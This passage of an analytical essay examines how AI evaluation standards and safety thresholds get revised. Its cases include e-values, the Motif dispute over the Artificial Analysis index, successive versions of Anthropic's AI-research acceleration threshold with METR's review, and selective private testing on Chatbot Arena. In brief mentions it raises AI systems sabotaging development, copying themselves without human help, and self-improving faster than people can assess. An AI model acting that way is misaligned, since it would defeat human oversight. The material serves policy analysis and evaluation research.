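or twice the limit, even though each decision looked safe when the planners made it. Grünwald's own total is 3, because it also counts the middle action when p is between 0.01 and 0.02, where the planners' rule forbids it. If the planners use 1/E in place of p, the average stays within the limit however the officials choose. An AI company that plans a small trial release, sees excellent safety results and then considers releasing the model to everyone is in the same position as these planners.

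Grünwald and Koning also prove converse results. Koning shows that a p-value allows alpha to be chosen freely after the results are known, with an average penalty of at most 1, only if its reciprocal is an e-value. Grünwald shows that if a rule keeps the average harm within the limit and no other such rule improves on it, it must be based on an e-value. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2025) extends this to different assumptions about how someone might choose alpha. When alpha is fixed, the paper's theory yields Neyman and Pearson's classical test.

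### What flexibility costs

The guarantee applies only on average, so a reader who sees one report of significance at 0.01 cannot conclude that claims reported at that level are false alarms only 1% of the time. Koning considered requiring the error rate to be correct for every alpha an analyst might choose, but this would leave no useful tests. It would even forbid an analyst with p at most 0.01 from making the more cautious claim of significance at 0.02.

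E-values also make real differences harder to detect. In the example with 65 wins and 35 losses, an exact one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.0018, while 1/E is 0.018, ten times as large. In one of Koning's examples, an ordinary test at 0.05 rejects when the data are about 3.14 times as probable under the alternative as under "no effect", while the e-value test requires them to be 20 times as probable.

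The loss of power depends on the size of the effect. If a one-sided test at 0.05 would detect a certain difference 80% of the time, using the likelihood ratio for that difference as an e-value instead lowers the chance of detecting it to about 52%. Getting back to 80% takes about 90% more data, or roughly 450 more tasks for a 500-task benchmark. Grünwald finds a similar loss for confidence intervals, which become at least about 1.4 times as wide.

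Many e-values remain valid even if the evaluator checks the results repeatedly and stops early for any reason. But Grünwald warns that statisticians have yet to develop good e-values for many problems that p-values already cover.

The evaluator must also choose the e-value before seeing the data. Someone who knew the newer model would win 65 of the 100 tasks would have multiplied the stake by 1.3 for each win and 0.7 for each loss, and ended with about 97 rather than 54. Choosing the bet in hindsight breaks the guarantee, just as choosing alpha in hindsight does with p-values. E-values therefore let an evaluator change how much evidence a decision requires after seeing the scores, but not the tasks, the answer key or the weights.

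### Telling a principled change from an ad hoc one

The philosopher Imre Lakatos, who asked when scientists may rescue a theory from a failed prediction, is a better guide to those changes. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Le Verrier calculated where it should be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. When Mercury's motion also differed from the theory's predictions, Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it.

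Both proposals came after the failed predictions, so timing alone does not make a change ad hoc. Lakatos called a change progressive if it made new predictions and some of them came true. He called a change ad hoc if it made no new predictions, if all its new predictions failed, or if it was a patch unconnected to the ideas that guided the research.

Lakatos was writing about theories, but his distinction suggests three tests for a revised standard:

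- **Does the reason apply to results that went the other way?** OpenAI's February audit of SWE-bench Verified fell short here, because it mainly looked for undeserved failures. METR's correction to its curves applied to every model and lowered recent scores, which makes it hard to explain as an attempt to exaggerate progress.
- **Does it predict anything new?** The suspicion that models had memorised SWE-bench Verified predicted that disguising its projects would lower scores, as Chen and colleagues found.
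- **Does anyone rescore the old results?** If not, nobody can tell how much of the next rise in scores comes from the new rule.

The second test is too strict for simple mistakes. A wrong sum in an answer key needs correcting even if the correction predicts nothing. Lakatos also set no deadline for a prediction to come true, and Paul Feyerabend objected that nobody ever has to abandon a theory under his criterion. People who revise a benchmark can avoid this problem by naming the results that would count against the new version and a date for checking them. The fairest check uses models released after the revision, because nobody could have chosen the new rule to suit those models' scores.

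### Motif and the Artificial Analysis index

A dispute in South Korea in 2026 involved both kinds of change. The ranking firm Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks, and the country's science ministry used it to help choose teams for a national programme to build AI models. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두* (서, 2026) described the scoring before the ministry announced its decision. The index counted for 25 points out of 100, a national agency's benchmarks for 15, expert reviews for 35 and user reviews for 25.

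The startup Motif Technologies had the best index score, with 47 against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research, but the ministry eliminated it on 18 August. Edaily's *AAII 1위 모티프 탈락 이유는 ‘사용성 평가’…국가대표 AI, 프론티어 프로젝트와 연계* (2026) reports that the ministry gave the usability assessment as the reason. *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (이, 2026) lists final totals of 65.8 points for Motif and 69.0 for LG, the lowest-scoring company that remained.

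*Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif filed an objection asking for the detailed scores and criteria, and that the ministry defended its weights and promised a decision within 15 days. *모티프, 독파모 탈락 이의신청…해외선 '벤치마크 무용론'* (김, 2026) reports that Motif also wanted benchmarks to count for more. Asking for the detailed scores would have been reasonable whoever had lost, but asking for new weights was a proposal to change the rule after the result.

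The choice of weights could have decided which company was eliminated. Suppose the ministry converted index scores in proportion, so that Motif received 11.75 of the 25 points for its score of 47 and LG received 7.75 for its 31. If the index had counted for 40% of the total, with the other components scaled down in proportion, Motif would have had 62.0 points and LG 61.4, putting LG last. Someone who knew the component scores could therefore have eliminated either company by choosing between two plausible weights.

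Others doubted Motif's index score. 서 (2026), in *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변…"에이전트 성능 위한 협업*, found that the American data company AfterQuery had described itself as the sole data partner for Motif's model. AfterQuery sells data and training methods for improving weak benchmark results, and it advertised Motif's scores on τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench 2.1, two of the index's nine tests. Motif's chief executive replied that the company had bought the data to improve its model on a wide range of tasks, and that this improvement had raised the scores.

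On 4 September, 17 days after the elimination, Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 of the index, which doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers. Later that month, version 4.3 replaced both tests that AfterQuery had advertised. The timing could suggest that Artificial Analysis was reacting to the Motif affair, but its co-founder George Cameron denied this in an interview (장, 2026, *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*). He said the company had been increasing the share of private tests for some time and that it used the same method for every model.

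| Version (2026) | Main changes | Weight of tests with private questions or answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1, June | Newer, harder tests of multi-step work with tools | 20% |
| 4.2, 4 September | Added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, removed GPQA Diamond | 40% |
| 4.3, September | Replaced τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 45% |
| 5.0, October | Added new coding and science tests, removed or upgraded several others | 60% |

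Most of the evidence fits Cameron's account. The move towards practical work began in June, before the dispute. In its September announcement, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had been building parts of version 5 for months and was releasing some of them early because models were improving quickly. AA-Briefcase consists of simulated business projects with thousands of files, which the company could hardly have created in 17 days. The controversy may still have affected when the company released the changes, but 장 cites no evidence of a connection beyond the timing. The new version could not have affected the ministry's decision, which was based on version 4.1.1.

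The stated reasons apply to every model, so the revisions largely pass the first of the three tests. Public questions are easier for any company to train for. However, version 4.2 also gave 10% of the weight to GDP.pdf, a public test, so preventing this kind of training was not the only aim. The revision also changed the order at the top. 장 reports that the old index placed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra below Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 on 3 September, and that the new one placed it second overall a day later. Someone looking for favouritism could make as good a case about OpenAI as about Motif, which is a reason to distrust arguments based on timing alone.

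The second test gives a less clear result. If some developers had trained their models for the public tests, those models should lose ground on private tests of similar skills. The same prediction would apply to Motif's lead, but neither September announcement discusses Motif or compares results on the public and private tests. Artificial Analysis said in September that the private share would rise again in version 5, and it did. *AI Index Update Bases 60% on Private Tests or Held-Out Answers* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates that version to 27 October. The company followed its plan, but that doesn't show that the new tests measure ability better.

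Version 5 was a much larger change than the disputed one. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science among the additions, with 15% of the weight each. The company dropped four tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, which it replaced with a version called HLE-Diamond. It also gave knowledge work, coding, science and general ability a quarter of the weight each. None of the nine tests behind Motif's score of 47 remained in its original form.

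Artificial Analysis (2026) has a good record of rescoring models after corrections. In August it changed the AI model that graded several tests and updated all its published scores, most of which moved by less than a point. In November it regraded every model on a physics test after the test's creators improved the grading. Scores are harder to compare across larger revisions. GPT-6 Astra had 61 points on the old index on 3 September, but 53 under version 4.3. A ministry that uses the index to choose between companies therefore needs to name the version in advance and score every entrant on it.

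## Safety thresholds that developers set for themselves

Several AI companies have safety policies that list dangerous abilities and describe what the company will do once its models have them. These thresholds are promises as well as ways of measuring. A ministry makes a smaller promise of this kind when it names in advance the version of an index it will use, because the companies competing for its support can plan on that basis. Evidence can show that a safety threshold is in the wrong place, just as it can show that an answer key is wrong. But evidence alone does not release a company from its promise to the employees, regulators and members of the public who may have relied on the threshold.

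### Rules of thumb and promises

The philosopher John Rawls distinguished two kinds of rule in "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955). Some rules summarise past decisions. Someone who has often decided whether to tell a dying person the truth may adopt a rule to avoid working out each case again. Anyone may set such a rule aside when a case looks different, because it has no authority beyond the decisions it summarises. Other rules create a practice. Three strikes make an out only because baseball has that rule, so a batter who asks for a fourth because it would be best overall has misunderstood the game.

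Rawls treated promising as a practice in which people give up the right to reconsider later, so that others can plan. He still thought people could criticise and reform a practice. A legislator may change a law to get better results, but a judge has to apply it as it stands. By analogy, evidence can justify changing a safety threshold, but the people applying it to a particular model may not change it as they go.

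A company's safety threshold is partly a summary of what its researchers believe about where danger begins and partly a rule that outsiders can rely on.

The social theorist Jon Elster studied why people bind themselves in advance. His model in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) is Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore any request for release because he knows the Sirens' song will change his judgement. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster doubted that constitutions work this way, since the people who write them are often binding others. A company that writes its own safety policy is closer to Ulysses because it is binding itself, but if it can rewrite the policy whenever it likes, no one can hold it to the original terms.

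### Whether good evidence is enough

These ideas support an argument against revising a threshold merely because it seems wrong:

1. A threshold assures other people only if they can expect the company to keep it when keeping it is costly.
2. It becomes costly when a model is about to cross it, because the company has then spent the money and wants to use the model.
3. If the company may revise the threshold on its own fresh judgement at that point, other people have only that judgement to rely on.
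4. They would have had that judgement without any threshold, so the threshold gives them no extra assurance.
5. So good evidence that a threshold is wrong is not enough to justify changing it.

Under this argument, new evidence can give a developer a good reason to ask for a looser threshold, but the developer still has to ask, just as a borrower who learns that the lender no longer needs the money still has to ask for more time. The argument applies only to loosening a threshold, because people who relied on a promise rarely object to getting more than they were promised.

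One argument for letting developers revise their own safety thresholds is that a threshold can turn out to be mistaken. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, required stronger safeguards for any model that could survive and copy itself without human help. A year later, the company concluded that this ability, at the level it had specified, did not call for those safeguards. If the company was right, keeping the rule would have taken effort without making anyone safer.

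Both sides have a point, and the effect of allowing revisions can depend heavily on who approves them, as an invented example shows. Suppose a threshold would stop a company in 100 cases and is mistaken in 20 of them. Under commercial pressure, the company finds reasons to revise it in 60 cases, including all 20 where it is mistaken. If the company can revise freely, it removes the 20 mistaken thresholds but also 40 sound ones. A ban on revision keeps all 80 sound thresholds but also the 20 mistaken ones. If revisions need approval from outside reviewers, who approve 18 of the 20 justified revisions and 8 of the 40 unjustified ones, 72 sound thresholds and two mistaken ones remain.

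This suggests a compromise in which the company would give notice of a change before it takes effect and wait long enough that the change cannot help the model that prompted it. Someone without a stake in the result would have to consent, and the policy would specify in advance what kinds of reason justify an amendment. Constitutions use similar devices, such as delays and special majorities. Elster warned that these devices can also prevent a good response to an emergency, so a company might reasonably let changes that make a threshold stricter take effect faster.

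### Anthropic's threshold, version by version

Since October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has included a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The worry is that such systems could improve their successors faster than people can assess the risks. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the company's reasons for most of the changes below.

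| Version | What crosses the threshold | Anthropic's reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | No separate threshold for AI research | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Automating an entry-level researcher's work, or dramatically speeding up progress | Progress could outrun the company's ability to evaluate risks |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate thresholds | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards |
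| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Part of a complete rewrite |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models that could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers, or progress at twice the rate expected without AI's help | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI helped much | To exclude cases where overall progress is steady or slowing |

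Versions 2.2, 3.2 and 3.3 did not change this threshold, though version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, released in February 2026, dropped the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. It is fair to replace a threshold because it is hard to measure, but one would also expect measurement to get harder as models approach the threshold, so people relying on the old rule lost it when it was most likely to matter. The rule mainly required a written case that the company had dealt with the risks from misaligned models, and this requirement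 partly survives in the regular risk reports that the new version introduced.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the remaining trigger at a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified the rate of progress. The company called this a clarification that did not significantly change the substance, but the two meanings differ greatly.

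The policy's own example shows how far apart the two meanings are. Suppose that in a normal year computing power for training triples and better algorithms make it three times as effective, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means squaring that gain, to 81 times. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27, or 3³, which means improving three times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes 3², or nine, times as much labour. In the same model, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress by only about 20%. A company that took the threshold to mean doubled productivity would therefore have crossed it much earlier.

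The July change also made the threshold harder to cross. Suppose progress on some index ran at 12 points a year before AI helped, still runs at 12, and would have fallen to 6 without AI. That meets version 3.1's doubling requirement, because progress is twice what it would have been without AI. Version 3.4 requires twice the earlier rate, or 24 points a year. It also requires that continuing the trend "seems likely" to bring further acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could". Any acceleration that meets the new test would also have met the old one.

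Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that steady progress is not a sign of this, even if AI does much of the work. That reasoning is good for that aim, but the safeguards attached to the threshold also serve another. They include logging all critical AI development and checking it for sabotage by AI systems or people. In the example above, AI accounts for half of all progress, so this oversight would matter just as much as if progress were speeding up.

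### What the critics say Anthropic gave up

The rewrite also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

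The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz regards Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy as going back on a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that the company abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who argued for the rewrite, thinks such specific commitments were a mistake and that aspirational goals work better. He was not at the company when it made the commitments.

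Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. This may be true, but it doesn't show that any threshold was in the wrong place. It is an objection to the burden of keeping the commitment, and the thresholds were supposed to hold despite such burdens. A footnote in version 2.0 already let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The company gave up the general commitment even though, as it wrote in version 3.0, the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

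Critics had an earlier reason for concern because version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 14 May 2025, excluded most insiders from the threats that one security standard had to withstand. Anthropic put that standard into effect eight days later, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued in the changelog that the few employees who could steal a model add little to the risks the standard was meant to address. Even if that is correct, the change would still have left outsiders unsure whether the company had met its standard or lowered it.

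Anthropic still makes some conditional commitments, but it decides whether their conditions are met. If it has a model that crosses the research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Crossing the threshold can also require an outside review of the company's risk report.

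### The dispute of November 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

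METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the researchers concerned, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not. The narrower wording had taken effect only a week before 15 July. Timing alone proves little, as the argument over the Artificial Analysis index showed, but it does raise the question of whether Anthropic had already met the older test.

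Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so its filings with the US securities regulator had to describe risks to investors. In an amended filing of 2 November, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Three days later METR published its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the rate were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

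Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report. On 6 November, Cotra compared the report's findings with the policy's wording and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. On 9 November, the company wrote that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The next day, in a second amended filing, the company announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress.

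These last two statements are compatible, because a company can expect its next models to double the pace even if its latest model has not. By mid-November, Cotra and Anthropic agreed that the company had met the threshold, Cotra because of progress that METR had measured and Anthropic because of progress it expected.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

The pace of progress is a question of fact, but estimates of it vary widely. On METR's main measure, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the evaluators analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential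 RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that the underlying pace had not changed, but that this is hard to maintain once unreleased models are added.

The cause of the acceleration is also a question of fact. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. More data could narrow all of these estimates. People who agreed on them all could still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, for four reasons.

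The policy doesn't specify whether the pace of "AI progress" refers to Anthropic's models or everyone's. METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4, both about measurement. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. But if the rule is about the whole field, 1.4 could be the relevant figure even if both figures are accurate.

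One of the rule's two comparisons is with the rate of progress Anthropic would "expect" without significant help from AI. This probably means the pace people would have expected before AI helped much, in which case METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old pace is very close to double. It could instead mean the pace today with the same staff and computers but no AI. METR's estimates would then fall short of double. They attribute 80% of the increase to AI, so progress without AI would be running at 1.18 times the old pace, and the actual pace is only 1.6 times that. If AI's share stayed at 80%, the actual pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old pace to be double. However, this second reading would make another clause nearly pointless, because the rule also requires it to be plausible that automation is responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and any doubling over what would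 happen without AI is entirely due to AI.

The policy does not specify how sure the company must be that the true figure is above two. If METR's interval is treated as a probability distribution centred on 1.9, the chance of that is roughly 40%. If missing a real acceleration would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the probability threshold worked out earlier would be 10%, and the company should have acted in August. Someone who requires the doubling to be more likely than not would have waited.

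Anthropic must get an outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses this threshold) and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot assess its conclusions. But the threshold is a doubled pace, which describes a series of models. In November, the company said it had met the threshold but judged that its newest released model had not. It is unclear from the wording which model, if any, is now "highly capable".

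Answering these questions requires what Rawls would call a judge, someone who interprets the rule as it stands, because further measurement would not settle them. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer fills this role. The officer is an Anthropic employee who can also propose changes to the rule.

The disagreement over expectations is less serious than it looks because, since version 3.1, the policy has allowed the company to "observe or expect" a doubling. Benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for the scores will act late. Zinner reports that Anthropic admitted in its 2 November filing that it had previously noticed an acceleration only after it had occurred. Declaring the threshold met on a forecast is the cautious choice, and it counts against the suspicion that the company would always interpret the rule in its own favour.

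### Evidence that outsiders could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and indicate where they depended on redacted material. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help others do it.

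The redactions make some parts of the threshold harder to contest than others. Readers can examine the published index scores and argue about the factor of 1.9. The claim that AI causes most of the acceleration is much harder to assess because, as Cotra points out, METR's reasons for it are missing. Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether the trend is likely to lead to still faster progress, is missing too. According to Zinner, so are forecasts for future models. Anthropic's announcement of 10 November rests on expectations of that kind, but the filing did not specify the models, the amount of acceleration expected, or its timing.

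An outsider therefore has to trust METR on the cause and Anthropic on the forecast. There is some reason to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic for the work, though it accepted free use of the company's models, and it published a judgement about the July models that was not in the company's public report. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second group of experts might read it differently, and nobody outside can find out. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting a report at all, and suggested that Congress ask to see the full report.

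The secrecy also makes future revisions harder to check. If Anthropic proposed new wording next year, saying that the current wording had caused a false alarm, outsiders could not tell whether it had.

### Who may amend the rules

Anthropic's policy lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed.

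Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI also committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year.

| Part of the compromise | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
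| Notice before a change | Publication by the day it takes effect | No set period |
| Delay | None | None |
| Outside consent | None; the board consults the Trust | None; the board can reverse a decision |
| Stated conditions for loosening | None for thresholds | Yes, for safeguards, if a rival acts without them |

OpenAI's main advantage is in the last row. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This addresses the same competitive worry that led Anthropic to rewrite its policy. People who rely on the framework know in advance which event could weaken it, and they can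 check at least some of the conditions.

OpenAI's highest threshold for AI research includes producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. That baseline is fixed, whereas Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. But a fixed baseline can go out of date, and OpenAI's leadership could still amend it.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for its safety work. In its policy, the company says it will try to avoid making these goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". It could apply the same principle to its safety thresholds.

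The Trust is the closest thing to an outside participant in either procedure. Since April 2026 it has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers, but it has only a right to be consulted on changes to the policy. Its independence is also limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

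Legislation would be a stronger form of outside consent, because a company cannot amend a statute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent full self-improvement by AI. His proposal would give lawmakers some of the power that the company's policy now gives to him and the board. A law would still need to define the speed it limits, and Anthropic reworded its own definition twice in the five months after the rewrite.

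Until then, the easiest improvement for either company would be to apply a looser threshold only to models whose training begins after the company publishes it. Models already in development would have to meet the old one. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to judge its July models by the April wording. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the latest on 2 December, three weeks after announcing that it had met the threshold, so it had not changed the wording again in response.

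## Who can contest a standard and what they need to do so

A company can make a safety threshold hard to challenge by withholding evidence, even if it leaves the threshold unchanged. Anyone can dispute the wording of Anthropic's policy, but disputing whether the company crossed the threshold is harder because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's report. Even when a standard is open to revision in principle, the people who run the test may be the only ones who can challenge it in practice.

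### Four conditions for effective criticism

The American philosopher Helen Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, starts from Duhem's point that data support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions. Scientists who share an assumption seldom notice it. Longino concludes that they need other people to criticise their data, reasoning and assumptions, and gives four conditions for such criticism to work:

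1. Critics have public venues, such as journals and conferences.
2. The community responds to criticism, and changes its views when the criticism is good.
3. Both sides recognise some public standards, which determine what counts as a relevant criticism.
4. Intellectual authority is equal but "tempered". An argument doesn't count for more because a powerful person makes it, though expertise can still matter.

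Under the third condition, a community needs good standards for its criticism to be objective, but it can only find out whether its standards are good by criticising them. This apparent circularity would be a serious problem only if people had to justify every standard at once. Longino answers that a standard keeps its authority only while it serves the community's aims in seeking knowledge, and that critics may appeal to a standard in one argument and attack it in another. For example, one critic can use the answer key of SWE-bench Verified to show that its tasks are too easy, and another can use the tasks to show that the key is wrong.

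Longino thinks people can keep an assumption that nobody has proved, but they should admit that it could be wrong and drop it if it conflicts with data they accept or with their own goals and values. Her view is close to Laudan's and, like his, gives little help to people who disagree about the aim.

People may also disagree about what counts as a standard. Knox, writing about psychiatry, notes that it can be unclear whether an assumption is one of the shared standards that Longino requires or a background assumption that people should be criticising. The rule that a fix is correct if it passes the hidden tests could be either. Longino acknowledges that an assumption everyone in a community shares will escape criticism, so she wants communities to be open to outsiders. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Rigor in AI* that AI researchers should ask whether their field's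 norms are appropriate, as well as whether they have followed them.

### The case for leaving standards alone

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that constant argument about fundamentals would hold a science back. In what he called normal science, specialists take their standards for granted, which frees them to work on narrow, difficult problems. If someone fails to solve one, colleagues blame the person rather than the theory. Settled standards also help specialists notice when something is wrong, because a surprising result stands out only against precise expectations. Kuhn thought scientists reconsider their standards mainly in a crisis, after many such surprises.

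The history of SWE-bench Verified partly supports Kuhn. Aggarwal and Hu had 2,186 failed fixes to regrade because so many developers had kept using the same 500 tasks. A benchmark that changed every month would have left much less evidence of its faults. But developers relied on those tasks for 18 months before OpenAI published its audit.

Open criticism also gives interested parties a way to create doubt. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how tobacco companies made the link between smoking and cancer look unsettled long after the evidence was strong. Delay was enough for the companies, even if they never won the argument. Every benchmark has faults, so a developer whose model fails a safety test could likewise keep raising one after another.

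Longino's conditions give some protection against bad-faith critics if the duty to respond applies to critics too, because someone who ignores every answer loses the right to further attention. But the conditions do not specify whether safeguards stay in place during a dispute. If safeguards lapse whenever someone disputes the test that triggered them, a developer gains by prolonging the dispute. Keeping them in place until the critic has made a case removes that incentive and still allows honest critics to be heard.

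### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023 and now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that accounts for each opponent's strength. A model that leads another by 20 points should win about 53% of their comparisons.

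Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models that developers were testing anonymously. They found 27 from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from university laboratories. Developers received the scores privately and could choose which variant to release, and the public saw only that variant's score.

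The site also showed some models more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Each battle gives a developer a real user's request, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, compared with a combined 29.7% for 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They found that the site had effectively stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though its official list of retired models had only 47.

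In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena's operators objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore shows that the data helps with the kind of requests Arena receives, but not how many points it would add on Arena itself.

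Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and the paper discloses this. The affiliation is a reason to check their work, but it also let them run an experiment that a critic without a model to submit could not have run. They could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

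### The best of 27

Arena replied that the two scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that tests many variants and publishes the best score benefits from this noise.

Suppose a developer tests n equally good variants, and each score has the same standard error. The highest score will on average be too high by that standard error multiplied by

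∫ x n φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx,

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of it below x. For 27 variants the integral is about 2.0. As a rough check, the probability that all 27 scores are less than two standard errors too high is 0.977²⁷, or about 54%, so the best score exceeds that level almost half the time.

The effect in points depends on the standard error. The intervals for Cohere's two copies imply a standard error of about 11 points. Arena estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points to the best score, which implies a standard error of about 5 points.

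| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | Points, if the standard error is 5 | Points, if it is 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

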